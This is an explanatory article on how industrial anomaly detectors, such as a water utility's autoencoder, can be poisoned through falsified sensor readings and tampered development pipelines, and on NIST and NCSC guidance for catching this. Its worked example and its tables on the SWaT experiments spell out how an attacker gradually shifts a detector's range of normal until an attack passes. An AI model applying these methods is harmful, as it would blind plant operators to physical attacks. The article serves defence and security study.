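# Secure development of machine-learning detectors: catching poisoned models before deployment

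## Anomaly detectors, poisoning and the stages of a model's development

An anomaly detector is a machine-learning model that learns what normal activity in a system looks like and raises an alert when a new observation differs from that pattern by more than a set amount. Organisations run such models on network traffic, payment records and sensor readings from industrial plants. The approach suits security work because normal activity is easy to record in large amounts, while examples of attacks are scarce and the next attack may resemble none of them. Its drawback is that the detector learns what is normal only from its training data. A person who can alter that data, or the code and files that turn it into a model, can make the detector miss an attack without causing any visible fault. A secure development life cycle is meant to prevent this. It is a fixed sequence of development stages,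 each with required security checks, records and responsible people.

### From readings to alerts

Many detectors are autoencoders, neural networks that compress an input into a shorter code and then reconstruct the input from that code. The code is too short to hold every detail, so during training the network learns regularities that recur in its data, such as the level in a tank rising while the inlet pump runs. It reconstructs an input nearly intact if the input has the same regularities, and distorts it otherwise. The anomaly score is the size of this distortion, called the reconstruction error.

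Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, give the arithmetic for a plant. At each moment t the detector receives a list of sensor readings and actuator states (which pumps run, which valves stand open). It rebuilds the list and takes the largest gap between any rebuilt value ŷ and the real value y:

r(t) = maxᵢ |ŷᵢ(t) − yᵢ(t)|

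The detector raises an alert only if r exceeds the detection threshold, τ, at every moment in a short window. If τ is 0.2 and the window covers three readings, errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.25 raise an alert, but errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 do not. The window prevents brief spikes from causing false alarms, but it slows detection. Raising τ also reduces false alarms, but lets more attacks through.

Other designs score an observation by its distance from the nearest training examples, or by how few training examples lie near it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues, 2026) compares eleven detectors of various designs, all of which learn from normal data alone.

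A supervised intrusion classifier, by contrast, is trained on labelled examples of benign and malicious activity and learns a boundary between them. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) deals with such a classifier for network traffic. Tampering with a classifier may leave one small pattern that moves malicious traffic to the benign side of the boundary, so a tester has to search for such patterns. An anomaly detector trained on normal data has no such boundary. It treats everything in its training data as normal, so poisoning would probably make its range of normal too wide. The obvious test is to replay known attacks and check whether their scores still exceed the threshold.

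Neither kind of model stays accurate indefinitely. Equipment wears and operators change settings, so normal behaviour drifts away from what the model learned. Kravchik and colleagues cite two public datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed, between which the drift was large enough to make a detector trained on the older data useless. Operators therefore retrain their detectors periodically on new data, and each retraining gives an attacker another chance to influence the detector.

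### Poisoning, and what it is not

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) distinguishes poisoning that targets a detector's availability, by making it raise many false alarms over valid data, from poisoning that targets its integrity, by making it miss an attack. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies the poisoning of plant detectors under availability, although the effect it describes is that real attacks go undetected. Because usage varies, the terms "false alarms" and "missed attacks" are safer.

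Gradual poisoning makes a detector miss attacks by widening the range of readings it treats as normal. The attacker supplies falsified readings that stay under the detection threshold, lets the detector retrain on them, and then falsifies the readings a little more, repeating this until the planned attack scores as normal. The attack then needs no special signal to avoid detection. Kravchik and Shabtai could make this method work only for a small set of attack types and magnitudes.

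A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. *Development-time threats*, guidance from the non-profit software-security community OWASP, gives the example of a fraud model that approves a transaction because it is for one specific amount. The attacker has to plant the association during development and later put the trigger into a live input. The model can work as intended on every other input.

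In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a live input so that an unpoisoned detector gives the wrong answer. The attack doesn't change the model, so inspecting the training data won't reveal it. Malicious code in a model file attacks the machine that loads the model. Some file formats, including Python's pickle, can run commands when a program loads the file, and OWASP reports that public model hubs have repeatedly carried files with such payloads. The model may still predict correctly, in which case testing its predictions won't expose the code. A malware scan, in turn, won't detect a backdoor that consists entirely of ordinary numbers among the model's weights.

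### One detector from sensor to retraining

Take an autoencoder that a water company trains on its own plant's readings, installs in the control room and retrains every month.

Data collection starts at the sensors, many of them at remote sites. Kravchik and colleagues assume an attacker who can replace or reprogram a sensor, or send false values down its cable, but cannot get into the guarded network behind it. The readings then accumulate in the historian, a server that stores the plant's record, where an intruder or an insider with write access could edit them. Data from outside involves more people. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* mentions a poisoned dataset on a hosting site such as Zenodo or Kaggle, a spoofed copy of a genuine dataset, and a labelling contractor whom the attacker has infiltrated or bribed. One basic protection is to store a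 hash of each export when it arrives. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes, so the company can detect later edits but not readings that were already false on arrival.

Preparation turns the exports into a training set. Engineers drop invalid rows, align timestamps, merge files and remove periods when the plant was under attack. Ozbek and colleagues point out that missing labels, misaligned time windows or careless merging can leave attack records in an archive that everyone assumes is normal. A data engineer, or whoever controls a data-processing library, could also leave them there on purpose. *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues, 2026) describes how an autoencoder trained on such data learns to reconstruct the attacks as well, and then classes them as benign in production. The paper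 proposes screening the training set beforehand and dropping records whose reconstruction follows an unusual pattern in the early rounds of training. This should help with accidents, but it is less clear that it would stop a careful attacker, since OWASP warns that poisoned samples can blend into the normal distribution and escape outlier filters.

During training, an attacker can also tamper with code, settings and third-party libraries. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that worsens a model's performance on chosen classes by manipulating the randomness used in training, without changing the data. The attacker could be a developer, the maintainer of an open-source package or a cloud firm that runs the training for the company. If the company starts from a model that someone else trained, the supplier could already have poisoned it. A provenance record lists the data, code, settings,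 people and machines that produced a model, so that an investigator can later trace a fault to its source.

During evaluation, the team sets the threshold and measures performance on data that the model has not seen. Anyone who can edit the evaluation data can hide a fault, and someone with access to the threshold can make the detector miss attacks without changing the network. For example, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.4 would let an attack whose errors stay around 0.3 go undetected.

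Packaging bundles the weights with everything else the detector needs to run, such as the scaling factors for each sensor, the threshold and the loading code. A person with write access to the storage could change the weights, substitute a different model or insert code that runs on loading. OWASP stresses that a change to any required file may alter the model's behaviour, so a check that covers only the weights is incomplete. A digital signature lets a recipient verify that the holder of a particular secret key signed exactly these files, but it does not show whether the training data was sound.

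The next stage is approval at the release gate, where a candidate model must pass stated checks before it may enter production. An insider might approve their own work or attach a test report from another version. Records help only if somebody acts on them. OWASP observes that an inventory of a model's components blocks nothing until an organisation builds a gate, review or query that uses it.

During deployment, an administrator or an intruder on the delivery path could replace the approved model file or change the threshold on the running system. Comparing the installed file's hash with the recorded one before the model loads catches a replaced file, unless the attacker could also change the recorded hash.

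Retraining starts again with sensor data, but the running detector now helps to select the data for its successor. Kravchik and colleagues assume that only readings that raised no alert enter the new training set. This keeps out crude falsification, but if what the detector classifies as normal has already shifted, it will apply the shifted standard to the next batch. Some documented cases of real poisoning exploited models' continuous updates. Vassilev and colleagues cite the millions of emails that attackers sent to corrupt Gmail's spam filter, and the near-duplicate ransomware samples that reached VirusTotal, a threat-intelligence service, through a virus-sharing platform. A company that puts only the first version of its detector through the release gate has no protection against poisoning through later updates.

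### Why a good held-out score is weak evidence

Developers usually judge a model on held-out data, records they set aside before training. Poisoning that degrades a model's overall performance usually shows up in standard measures such as precision and recall, according to Vassilev and colleagues, so a good score rules out some sabotage. The score is much less useful for detecting poisoning meant to make the model miss an attack.

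Evaluation on held-out records can miss poisoning because those records often come from the same source as the training records. Suppose 1,000 held-out records are labeled "normal", but ten are really traces of an attack, mislabeled because of a bad export. A sound detector alerts on those ten, and the evaluation counts ten false alarms. A detector trained on the same bad export doesn't alert on them and gets a better score. Kravchik and colleagues count a gradual poisoning attack as successful only if the retrained detector also raises no false alarms on normal data, so such an attack can pass a check on clean normal data as well.

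Ozbek and colleagues measured how much damage a clean test set can expose. They used data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, contaminated the normal training pool of each detector by between 1% and 10%, and left the validation and test data untouched. Their main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. Five of the eleven detectors show the pattern:

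| Detector | F1, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 under contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences of readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor (neighbourhood density) | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single readings | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest (random splits of the data) | 0.733 | 0.000 |

The sequence autoencoder had the best clean score of the eleven detectors, but lost half of it when the team added randomly chosen attack records equal to 1% of the training pool. This happened even though the team recalibrated the threshold on clean data for every contaminated model. The results come from one dataset, and the contamination was not optimised to do harm, so the ranking may not carry over to other plants. The team also raises a larger concern, that assuming clean validation and test data may be optimistic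 because the same fault can spread beyond the training set. Developers might then see only part of the losses in the right-hand column, or none of them.

The other reason is that held-out data may never contain the trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports tests on classifiers of handwritten digits and clothing images. The attack success rate, the share of inputs carrying the trigger that the model handles as the attacker wants, was between 0.967 and 1.000 in every condition. Accuracy on clean digits changed by no more than 0.0115, which few developers would investigate. Flipping labels, by contrast, visibly lowered ordinary accuracy. Small images are an easy target, and some of the poisoned fractions were large, up to 20%. But *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports a working backdoor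 in a network intrusion detector, again with no loss of clean performance, after changes to 0.001% of the training data, or one record in 100,000.

Testing every candidate on a reference set, which is data of known origin kept apart from the training pipeline, deals with the shared-source problem as long as the separation holds. The trigger remains a problem because testers cannot include a pattern they do not know, so they have to look for it in the model's behaviour.

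## Official guidance on secure development of models

Government agencies have published advice on nearly every stage described above, although they wrote little of it with detectors in mind. The most detailed comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which maintains the Secure Software Development Framework (SP 800-218), a general list of good practices for building software. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds tasks for AI models to that list. Developers need to use it alongside the original framework.

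### The four groups of practices in SP 800-218A

The framework sorts its practices into four groups. "Prepare the Organization" (PO) covers roles, tools, separate development environments and the criteria for security checks. "Protect Software" (PS) covers access to code, data and weights, and the records that accompany a release. "Produce Well-Secured Software" (PW) runs from design through data checks to testing, and "Respond to Vulnerabilities" (RV) begins when somebody finds a fault. Every practice contains numbered tasks, which Booth and colleagues rank as high, medium or low priority. Many tasks include recommendations, marked R, for what an organisation should do, and considerations, marked C, for what it should think about doing. For example, PW.3.1.R1 is the first recommendation under task PW.3.1.

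PW.3, the practice most relevant to poisoning, has no counterpart in the general framework. Under PW.3.1 (high priority), developers analyse data for signs of poisoning and tampering before they train or test a model on it. They also verify its integrity and, if known, its provenance. Under PW.3.2 (medium priority), they track where all the data came from and document which data have no known origin, so a reviewer can at least see which data to distrust. The water company could probably trace every export from its own historian, but perhaps not a set of attack recordings that it downloaded for testing.

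Two pieces of this advice need care when the model is an anomaly detector. First, Booth and colleagues list anomaly detection among the methods for screening training data. If the company screens new readings with the detector it already runs, it only repeats a check that an attacker who poisons the data gradually has planned for. An independent method, or a comparison with what the pumps and tanks can physically do, would probably catch more. Second, PW.3.3 recommends that developers include adversarial samples in both training and testing data. This suits a supervised classifier, but an anomaly detector would learn to treat those samples as normal, so they belong only in its test data.

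Three high-priority tasks protect the files. PS.1.1 extends secure code storage to models, weights and training pipelines, and limits access to the people and services that need it. Booth and colleagues also suggest that organisations consider preventing all human access to weights. PS.1.2 covers training and test data, whose integrity organisations should monitor continuously. PS.1.3 covers weights and configuration parameters, which organisations should keep separate from the training data and protect further in proportion to the risk. Examples of further protection include hashes, digital signatures and multi-party authorisation, which prevents one person from making a change alone. A detection threshold is ordinarily considered a configuration parameter, so PS.1.3 would also cover changes to it.

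For provenance, developers track the libraries, frameworks and pipelines that built the model under PS.3.2 (medium priority), and add hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation under PS.2.1 (also medium). A note under PO.3.3 lists attestations about training datasets as an example of evidence worth generating. An attestation is a signed statement that a named process produced a named file from named inputs. Archiving the files and supporting data behind each release (PS.3.1) has only a low priority, which seems too low for a detector that retrains every month. Booth and colleagues note under RV.3.1 that being able to review training data afterwards can help find the root cause of a fault. If a company discovers a missed attack in June but has deleted its March training set, it cannot tell whether the readings had already begun to shift in March. The priorities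 are only suggested starting points, so the company can rank PS.3.1 higher.

Several high-priority tasks cover testing before release. Under PW.4.4, an organisation verifies an acquired model's integrity and provenance, then scans and tests it before use. PW.7.2 recommends scanning all models for malware, backdoors and other security issues. PW.8.2 recommends testing all models for vulnerabilities and retesting them after retraining or the addition of a new data source. A detector retrained monthly therefore needs at least twelve rounds of tests a year, and Booth and colleagues advise automating such tests where possible. RV.2.2 covers criteria for when to stop using a model and when to return to an earlier version.

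### How far the tasks fit a small detector

Booth and colleagues wrote SP 800-218A for generative AI and dual-use foundation models, which they define as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters and capabilities that could seriously threaten security or public health. A plant's autoencoder is far smaller and only reproduces its input, so applying the guidance to it goes beyond the document's scope.

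Most of the guidance looks sound when extended to small models, because the tasks above concern files, people and records. A swapped weights file does the same kind of harm whatever its size. The advice on prompts and reward models does not apply. Small models are easier to govern in one respect, which is tracking what went into them. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that developers of large models struggle to track everything that went into the final weights, and advise them to document what their secure practices do not cover. A company whose training set is a year of its own sensor readings could keep the whole set and retrain from it whenever a question arose.

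A more serious gap is that Booth and colleagues exclude deployment and operation, along with most of the wider management of data. Gradual poisoning enters through a detector in operation. PW.8.2 covers the retrained model that results, but no task covers how the operator should secure a remote sensor. PW.1.1 does recommend that developers consider checking that a model cannot make significant security decisions without a person involved. For the water company, that might mean alerting the control room and leaving the valves to the operators. This limits the harm a bad alert can do, but it doesn't help with a missed attack, because the operators have nothing to review if the detector raises no alert.

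### NIST's overlays for predictive AI

A second NIST project fits detectors better. It starts from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy safeguards, called controls, such as access limits and vulnerability scans. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* defines predictive AI as analysing historical data with statistics and machine learning to predict outcomes, trends or behaviours, and lists classification services as an example. An intrusion classifier clearly fits this definition, and an anomaly detector that reconstructs expected readings seems to as well.

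NIST plans to publish the overlay for predictive AI as IR 8605A, with the general method in a companion volume, IR 8605. NIST (2026) released an annotated outline of both in January 2026 for discussion at a workshop. One of the outline's two use cases is predictive maintenance, in which a model reads sensor data, predicts equipment failures, issues work orders and then updates itself based on the maintenance the equipment actually needed. This model is similar to the water company's detector, which also depends on its own operating data but looks for attacks instead of failures. The outline also covers training, deployment and maintenance, whereas SP 800-218A stops before deployment.

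The sample controls come with short explanations of how they apply to models:

- Least privilege (AC-06) extends to machines. Organisations consider giving each training pipeline and monitoring service its own identity, with access only to specific datasets and files.
- Impact analysis (CM-04) covers changes to configuration, software and data pipelines, because a minor change could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour.
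- Vulnerability scanning (RA-05) takes place at deployment, after significant changes to the model or pipeline, and at intervals that the organisation sets.
- Quality metrics (SA-15(01)) can include the reliability of training data and resilience against known types of attack. NIST does not expect organisations to deploy models that miss the metrics they have defined.

The last of these, SA-15(01), comes closest to a release gate, and it would be new to many organisations. NIST assumes that users of the overlay already apply the catalogue's "moderate" baseline, a standard package of controls for systems whose failure would do moderate harm, and that package does not include SA-15(01). The moderate baseline may be too low for some plants, and NIST intends to revisit the assumption after feedback.

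The outline still gives little guidance on poisoning. NIST proposes to add the controls that a defender against poisoning would most want to read, but the outline only names them: provenance (SR-04), integrity checks on software and information (SI-07), change control (CM-03) and the restriction of inputs to trusted sources (SI-10(05)).

### What has appeared since the outline

NIST hoped to issue a draft of its first overlay early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, it moved the drafts of IR 8605 and IR 8605A to the third quarter, April to June 2026, and set 2027 for the final series if resources allow. The project page, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, as updated on October 20, 2026, still offers the January outline for download and lists no draft of either report, so for now an organisation that claims to follow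 the predictive overlay can only be following an outline.

The title of that page reflects the project's new name, COSIS, which replaced Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) on October 20. NIST attributes the change to an executive order of September 29, 2026, that directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". The new term does not describe how capable the models are. The use case now called "Using and Fine-Tuning Predictive SI" is the same one that includes pump maintenance. NIST has not changed its older documents, so anyone searching for guidance needs to use both terms.

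Related NIST work is less useful to a detector's owner. On November 9, 2026, NIST (2026) opened a draft by Maia Hamin for comment until December 18. The draft updates the attack taxonomy of Vassilev and colleagues and focuses on agentic systems, which act with limited human supervision. The update matters indirectly, because NIST builds the overlays by matching controls to the attacks in the taxonomy's 2025 edition. NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025), a preliminary draft, arranges AI security under the outcomes of the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework. According to *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq, the profile proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome and treats the use of AI in cyber defence as one of three focus areas. Detectors belong in that area, but a priority rank gives no guidance on how to test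 them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans guidance on incidents involving training data and models, and logging advice that covers provenance and forensic evidence. Such logs would help the water company investigate a poisoned release after the fact.

Other agencies have addressed data and industrial plants more directly. In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and allied agencies published *AI Data Security*, which treats the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift as the main risks. In December 2025 CISA and its partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the equipment that controls physical processes.

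### The British principles and the retrained model

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the most useful advice on retraining. The first edition, *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022), was developed from simulated attacks on a generic machine-learning workflow. The later edition, *Machine learning principles*, is also general and is intended for anyone who develops, deploys or operates a system with a machine-learning component, so it covers small detectors.

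In Principle 2.3, on tracking, NCSC points out that legitimate datasets and models change all the time, which makes a malicious change hard to tell from a routine update. It recommends version control that records who changed what and when, allows a review before the change takes effect, and can restore an earlier state. Every dataset and model should also have a named owner. Useful records for a trained model include the dataset it was trained on, its intended scope and a secure hash.

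NCSC's principle 2.1 gives blunter advice on supply chains than SP 800-218A. It advises developers to rely on techniques for finding poisoned records only as a last resort, when they cannot gather more trusted data, because researchers have tested these techniques mainly in academic settings. SP 800-218A lists data cleaning and filtering as ordinary methods, without that warning. NCSC's advice seems better for a security product, at least where the developer can instead record more of the plant's own data. Where an organisation cannot vet the people who label its data, NCSC suggests dividing the dataset so that no single labeller has access to all of it.

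NCSC also recommends starting with simple, interpretable models, because excess capacity gives attackers room to hide malware and makes a model's behaviour harder to explain. However, simplicity alone does not protect against poisoning. In the contamination tests by Ozbek and colleagues, local outlier factor, a classical method, lost more performance than either autoencoder listed earlier.

Principle 4.1 covers continual learning, which NCSC defines broadly enough to include any case in which data collected during operation affect the model's behaviour, such as monthly retraining. A retrained model may give quite different results from its predecessor, particularly on inputs near the limits of what the old one could handle, so NCSC says developers should treat it as a new model. Updates may need tests as rigorous as those for the first release. NCSC suggests running several models in parallel,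 or trying the updated one in an isolated environment, before the update goes live.

It also proposes an alarm that requires a person to verify the change when some measure of the model differs by a set amount from the original or from the previous update. The choice of baseline matters a great deal for gradual poisoning. Suppose the company reviews any update that widens the detector's range of normal by more than 10%, and an attacker widens it by 5% a month. If each monthly update is compared with the previous one, none reaches the limit, although the range grows by about 80% in a year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). If updates are compared with the original, the second one exceeds the limit, at 10.25% (1.05² = 1.1025). Legitimate drift will sometimes exceed it too, so the reviewer has to find out whether the plant really changed.

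### From stage to check

The table assigns the main tasks to the stages of the water company's detector. The third column names the record each task should produce, which goes somewhat beyond the guidance, since the guidance often describes a task without naming a record.

| Stage | Check | Evidence kept | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Verify the origin and integrity of each export | Source log, hashes, list of data of unknown origin | Booth and colleagues, PW.3.1 and PW.3.2 |
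| Preparation | Look for poisoning and tampering; review changes to the dataset | Screening results, version history with names and dates | Booth and colleagues, PW.3.1; NCSC, 2.3 |
| Training | Limit and monitor access to the pipeline; track its software | Access logs, versions of libraries and settings | Booth and colleagues, PO.5.1 and PS.3.2; NIST, AC-06 |
| Evaluation | Scan for malware and backdoors; test for vulnerabilities | Test report that names the exact model version | Booth and colleagues, PW.7.2 and PW.8.2 |
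| Packaging | Hash or sign the model and its components | Hashes or signatures for every file, including the threshold | Booth and colleagues, PS.2.1 |
| Approval | Compare the results with metrics that the organisation has defined | Metrics, results, name of the approver | Booth and colleagues, PO.4.1; NIST, SA-15(01) |
| Deployment | Scan the installed system; check the integrity of its files | Scan report, comparison of hashes | NIST, RA-05 and SI-07 (the latter only proposed) |
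| Retraining | Treat the result as a new model; retest it; be ready to roll back | Measures of divergence, last known good version | NCSC, 4.1; Booth and colleagues, PW.8.2 and RV.2.2 |

### Which of these texts bind anyone

Almost none of the official guidance directly imposes requirements on developers. SP 800-218A (Booth et al.) is voluntary for organisations outside government and describes itself as a starting point for a risk-based approach, not a checklist. NIST states that organisations are not required to use its overlays. NCSC offers its principles to help with decisions and says they are not a framework for grading a system.

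SP 800-53, the catalogue on which the overlays are based, has more force than they do. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that federal contractors must implement it under US procurement rules and under FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for government use, and that NIST's voluntary texts have repeatedly become part of regulations and contracts. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators and plaintiffs might similarly come to use the *Cybersecurity AI Profile* as a benchmark for reasonable care. This is a legal commentator's forecast about a preliminary draft, so it deserves limited weight.

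A buyer can also make the guidance binding by contract. Booth and colleagues describe agreements that specify which party carries out each task and how it will attest to having done so. If the water company buys its detector from a vendor, it could write PW.3.2 and PS.2.1 into the contract and refuse delivery without the list of data sources and the signatures. This is probably the most practical way for a small operator to get evidence that only the vendor has.

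### Guidance without a pass mark

A poisoned detector might pass even if its developers follow all the guidance in the table. Under PW.3.1, developers analyse data for signs of poisoning, but a team that runs one weak outlier filter has arguably done so. PW.7.2 recommends scanning for backdoors but doesn't state how many an adequate scanner must find. Under SA-15(01), the organisation defines its own metrics, and the people who define them may want the release to go ahead.

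Different sectors clearly need different thresholds for error rates. A plant detector that makes a decision every second makes 86,400 a day. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it would raise about 86 false alarms a day in the control room, and the operators would soon ignore it. A payment firm that checks 20,000 transactions a day would get 20 false alarms at the same rate, which a small team could review. The consequences of a missed attack also differ, so no single figure in a NIST document could suit both.

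But that reply doesn't apply to checks with a yes-or-no answer in every sector, such as whether the hash of the installed file matches the approved one, or whether a list of data of unknown origin exists. An agency could set a pass mark for these now. Where the pass mark must vary, guidance could still require an organisation to set it before training the candidate model and to have someone outside the development team approve it. The existing texts come close to this. PO.4.1 has organisations define criteria for security checks, and PW.2.1 provides for review by a qualified person who took no part in the design, although that person reviews the design and not the finished model. An organisation has to combine the two practices itself, and it needs evidence from real attacks to choose the pass mark.

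## A water-treatment detector retrained on falsified readings

The earlier example of a range that widens by 5% a month showed why the choice of baseline matters for a retrained detector. With a detector much simpler than an autoencoder, we can calculate how far each falsified reading moves the range.

### A centre that moves a little every month

Suppose the water company monitors a single level sensor. The company stores 100 readings and uses their mean as the centre. The detector accepts any reading within 10 units of the centre and raises an alert for the rest. Each month the company adds 50 new readings that raised no alert. For each one it drops a stored reading of average value, so the total stays at 100.

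An attacker who controls the sensor wants the detector to accept a false reading 28 units above the original centre. That reading would raise an alert today, so the attacker starts with values at the upper edge of the accepted range, 10 units above the centre. Each replaces an average reading and moves the mean up by 10/100 = 0.1 units, so fifty move it by 5 units. The accepted range now ends 15 units above the original centre, and the attacker continues from the new edge. After four months the centre has moved 20 units, the range ends at 30, and the 28-unit reading raises no alert.

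Suppose the company rejects any candidate whose centre has moved more than 6 units. If it measures from the previous version, it finds 5 units of movement every month and passes every candidate. If it measures from the first approved version, it finds 5 units in the first month and 10 in the second, so it rejects the second candidate. The version in production then accepts readings only up to 15 units above the original centre, so the attack at 28 would still raise an alert.

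Which readings the company drops matters somewhat. If it drops the oldest ones, the second month's update removes the last genuine readings and moves the centre by 7.5 units. An attacker who knows about the limit of 6 would then have to falsify the readings a little less.

The company could also keep every reading. Let n be the number of readings at the start, m the number of falsified readings since then, and r the distance from the centre to the edge of the accepted range. Each falsified reading moves the centre less than the one before, because the store has grown. If the detector recalculates the centre after every reading, the steps add up to about:

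shift ≈ r · ln((n + m)/n)

| Month | Falsified readings so far | Shift, store fixed at 100 | Shift, growing store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 5.0 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 100 | 10.0 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 200 | 20.0 | 11.0 |
| 10 | 500 | 50.0 | 17.9 |

With a growing store, the attacker needs at least eleven months instead of four. The monthly steps also shrink, so comparing the detector with its previous version is even less likely to catch them. The drawback is that the detector adapts just as slowly to genuine changes in the plant, which were the reason for retraining it.

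Both results come from Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. They credit the growing-store case to an earlier analysis by Nelson and Joseph, and show that the reassuring result no longer holds once the store has a fixed size. The attacker's progress is then proportional to the number of false readings, and it changes little whether the detector drops the oldest, a random or an average reading. A larger store slows the attack. With 1,000 readings instead of 100, each false reading moves the centre by only 0.01 units. They also tested a detector trained on 250 real web requests against 20 kinds of attack. It dropped the stored request nearest to each new one, but the centre still moved steadily towards the attack, at about half the rate given by the fixed-store formula.

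### Two limits on the attacker

In the example, every new reading is false. Kloft and Laskov also consider an attacker who supplies only a fraction ν of the training data, while the average of the genuine data stays at the original centre. If the detector keeps accepting all the genuine data, the expected shift never exceeds r · ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack lasts. With r = 10, an attacker who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by about 0.5 units, and one who supplies half can move it by 10.

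This helps protect a web server with thousands of visitors, but it doesn't help much with a single sensor, because whoever controls the sensor supplies all its readings. The company can impose a similar limit, though, by filling 70% of every training set with archived readings that it trusts. If all the new readings are false and lie at the upper edge, the centre c settles where c = 0.3 × (c + 10), which is about 4.3 units. The archive limits the influence of genuine changes just as much, so somebody has to renew it when the plant changes.

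The other limit concerns false alarms. When the centre moves up by 5 units, genuine readings more than 5 units below the original centre start to raise alerts. Kloft and Laskov propose reloading a safe earlier state and pausing updates if the false-alarm rate exceeds a set level. But an attacker who has replaced the sensor's signal can prevent these alarms, because no genuine readings reach the detector. The company would see them only if it replayed archived genuine readings through each candidate.

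Even that may not be enough for an autoencoder, because it has no single centre to move and can learn to reconstruct an attack while still reconstructing normal data well.

### The SWaT experiment

Kravchik and colleagues demonstrated this in 2021 using recordings from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down plant in Singapore that purifies water in six stages. The dataset contains the states of 51 sensors and actuators, recorded every second over seven days of normal operation and four days that included 36 attacks.

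The attacker in their test controls one sensor and knows everything about the detector, including its weights and retraining schedule. Kravchik and colleagues defend the assumption of full knowledge because state-sponsored groups commonly attack industrial plants. The plant's controller and the detector receive the same false values. The team used seven of the recorded attacks, all on sensors that measure the water level in a tank. In each, the false level makes the controller overfill a tank or pump it too low, which can damage the pumps. The true levels during the recorded attacks are unknown, so the team simulated the attacks by making the same changes to normal recordings.

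The team retrained the autoencoder after each falsified stretch of readings, which they call a poisoning sample. They stopped when the detector missed the attack without raising false alarms on normal data, or after 300 attempts. They also varied the sequence length, which is the number of consecutive readings the autoencoder reconstructs together. This setting is separate from the window over which errors must exceed the threshold before an alert.

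The table gives the number of poisoning samples that the more successful of the two methods needed. Thresholds are fractions of a sensor's normal range.

| Attack number and false level | Threshold | Length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3: slow rise | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 16: slow fall | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| 31: below the low mark | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
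| 7: above the upper danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| 32: above the upper danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 33: above the high mark | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| 36: below the lower danger mark | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

At a sequence length of 2, all seven attacks succeeded, four of them after a single sample. Longer sequences stopped only attack 16 but slowed most of the others. The second method did worse, succeeding with four attacks at length 30.

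The threshold also had a strong effect. At a threshold of 0.2, attacks 3 and 16 needed only one or two samples at every sequence length, so the team repeated them at 0.1. The lower threshold stopped attack 16 at sequence lengths of 10 and above. Attack 3 still succeeded but needed up to eight samples.

If each sample needs its own retraining, as in the experiment, an attack with one sample takes a month at the water company, and an attack with 39 takes more than three years. Kravchik and colleagues doubt that very long attacks are practical, because normal drift in the plant can undo the poisoning and an operator may notice the false readings. They also found that the attacks often needed more falsified data than there was original training data. These problems apply to the attacks in the last column of the table, but hardly at all to those that need one or two samples.

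A more important limitation is that the team worked only with recordings. In a working plant, the controller reacts to a false level by starting a pump or closing a valve, which changes the other readings. The attacker has to allow for those changes, and may disturb the plant before the detector has learned to miss the main attack. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the work to Tennessee Eastman, a simulated industrial process, and concluded that dynamically controlled systems are difficult to poison. The 2021 results are therefore best read as showing what the learning method allows, and probably overstate how easy the attack would be in a real plant.

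### Why the first test found the detector resilient

A year earlier, Kravchik and Shabtai had reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tried to poison the same kind of autoencoder to hide ten attacks from the same dataset, including all seven in the table above, and found it resilient in every case. They could hide four of the attacks only after reducing their size, such as by cutting attack 16 from a magnitude of 0.893 to 0.551. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these four. The fourth needed no poisoning, because in its reduced form its error was already below the threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it.

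Several parts of the set-up changed between the two papers:

| | Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020 | Kravchik and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack data | Values recorded during the attacks | Same changes applied to normal recordings |
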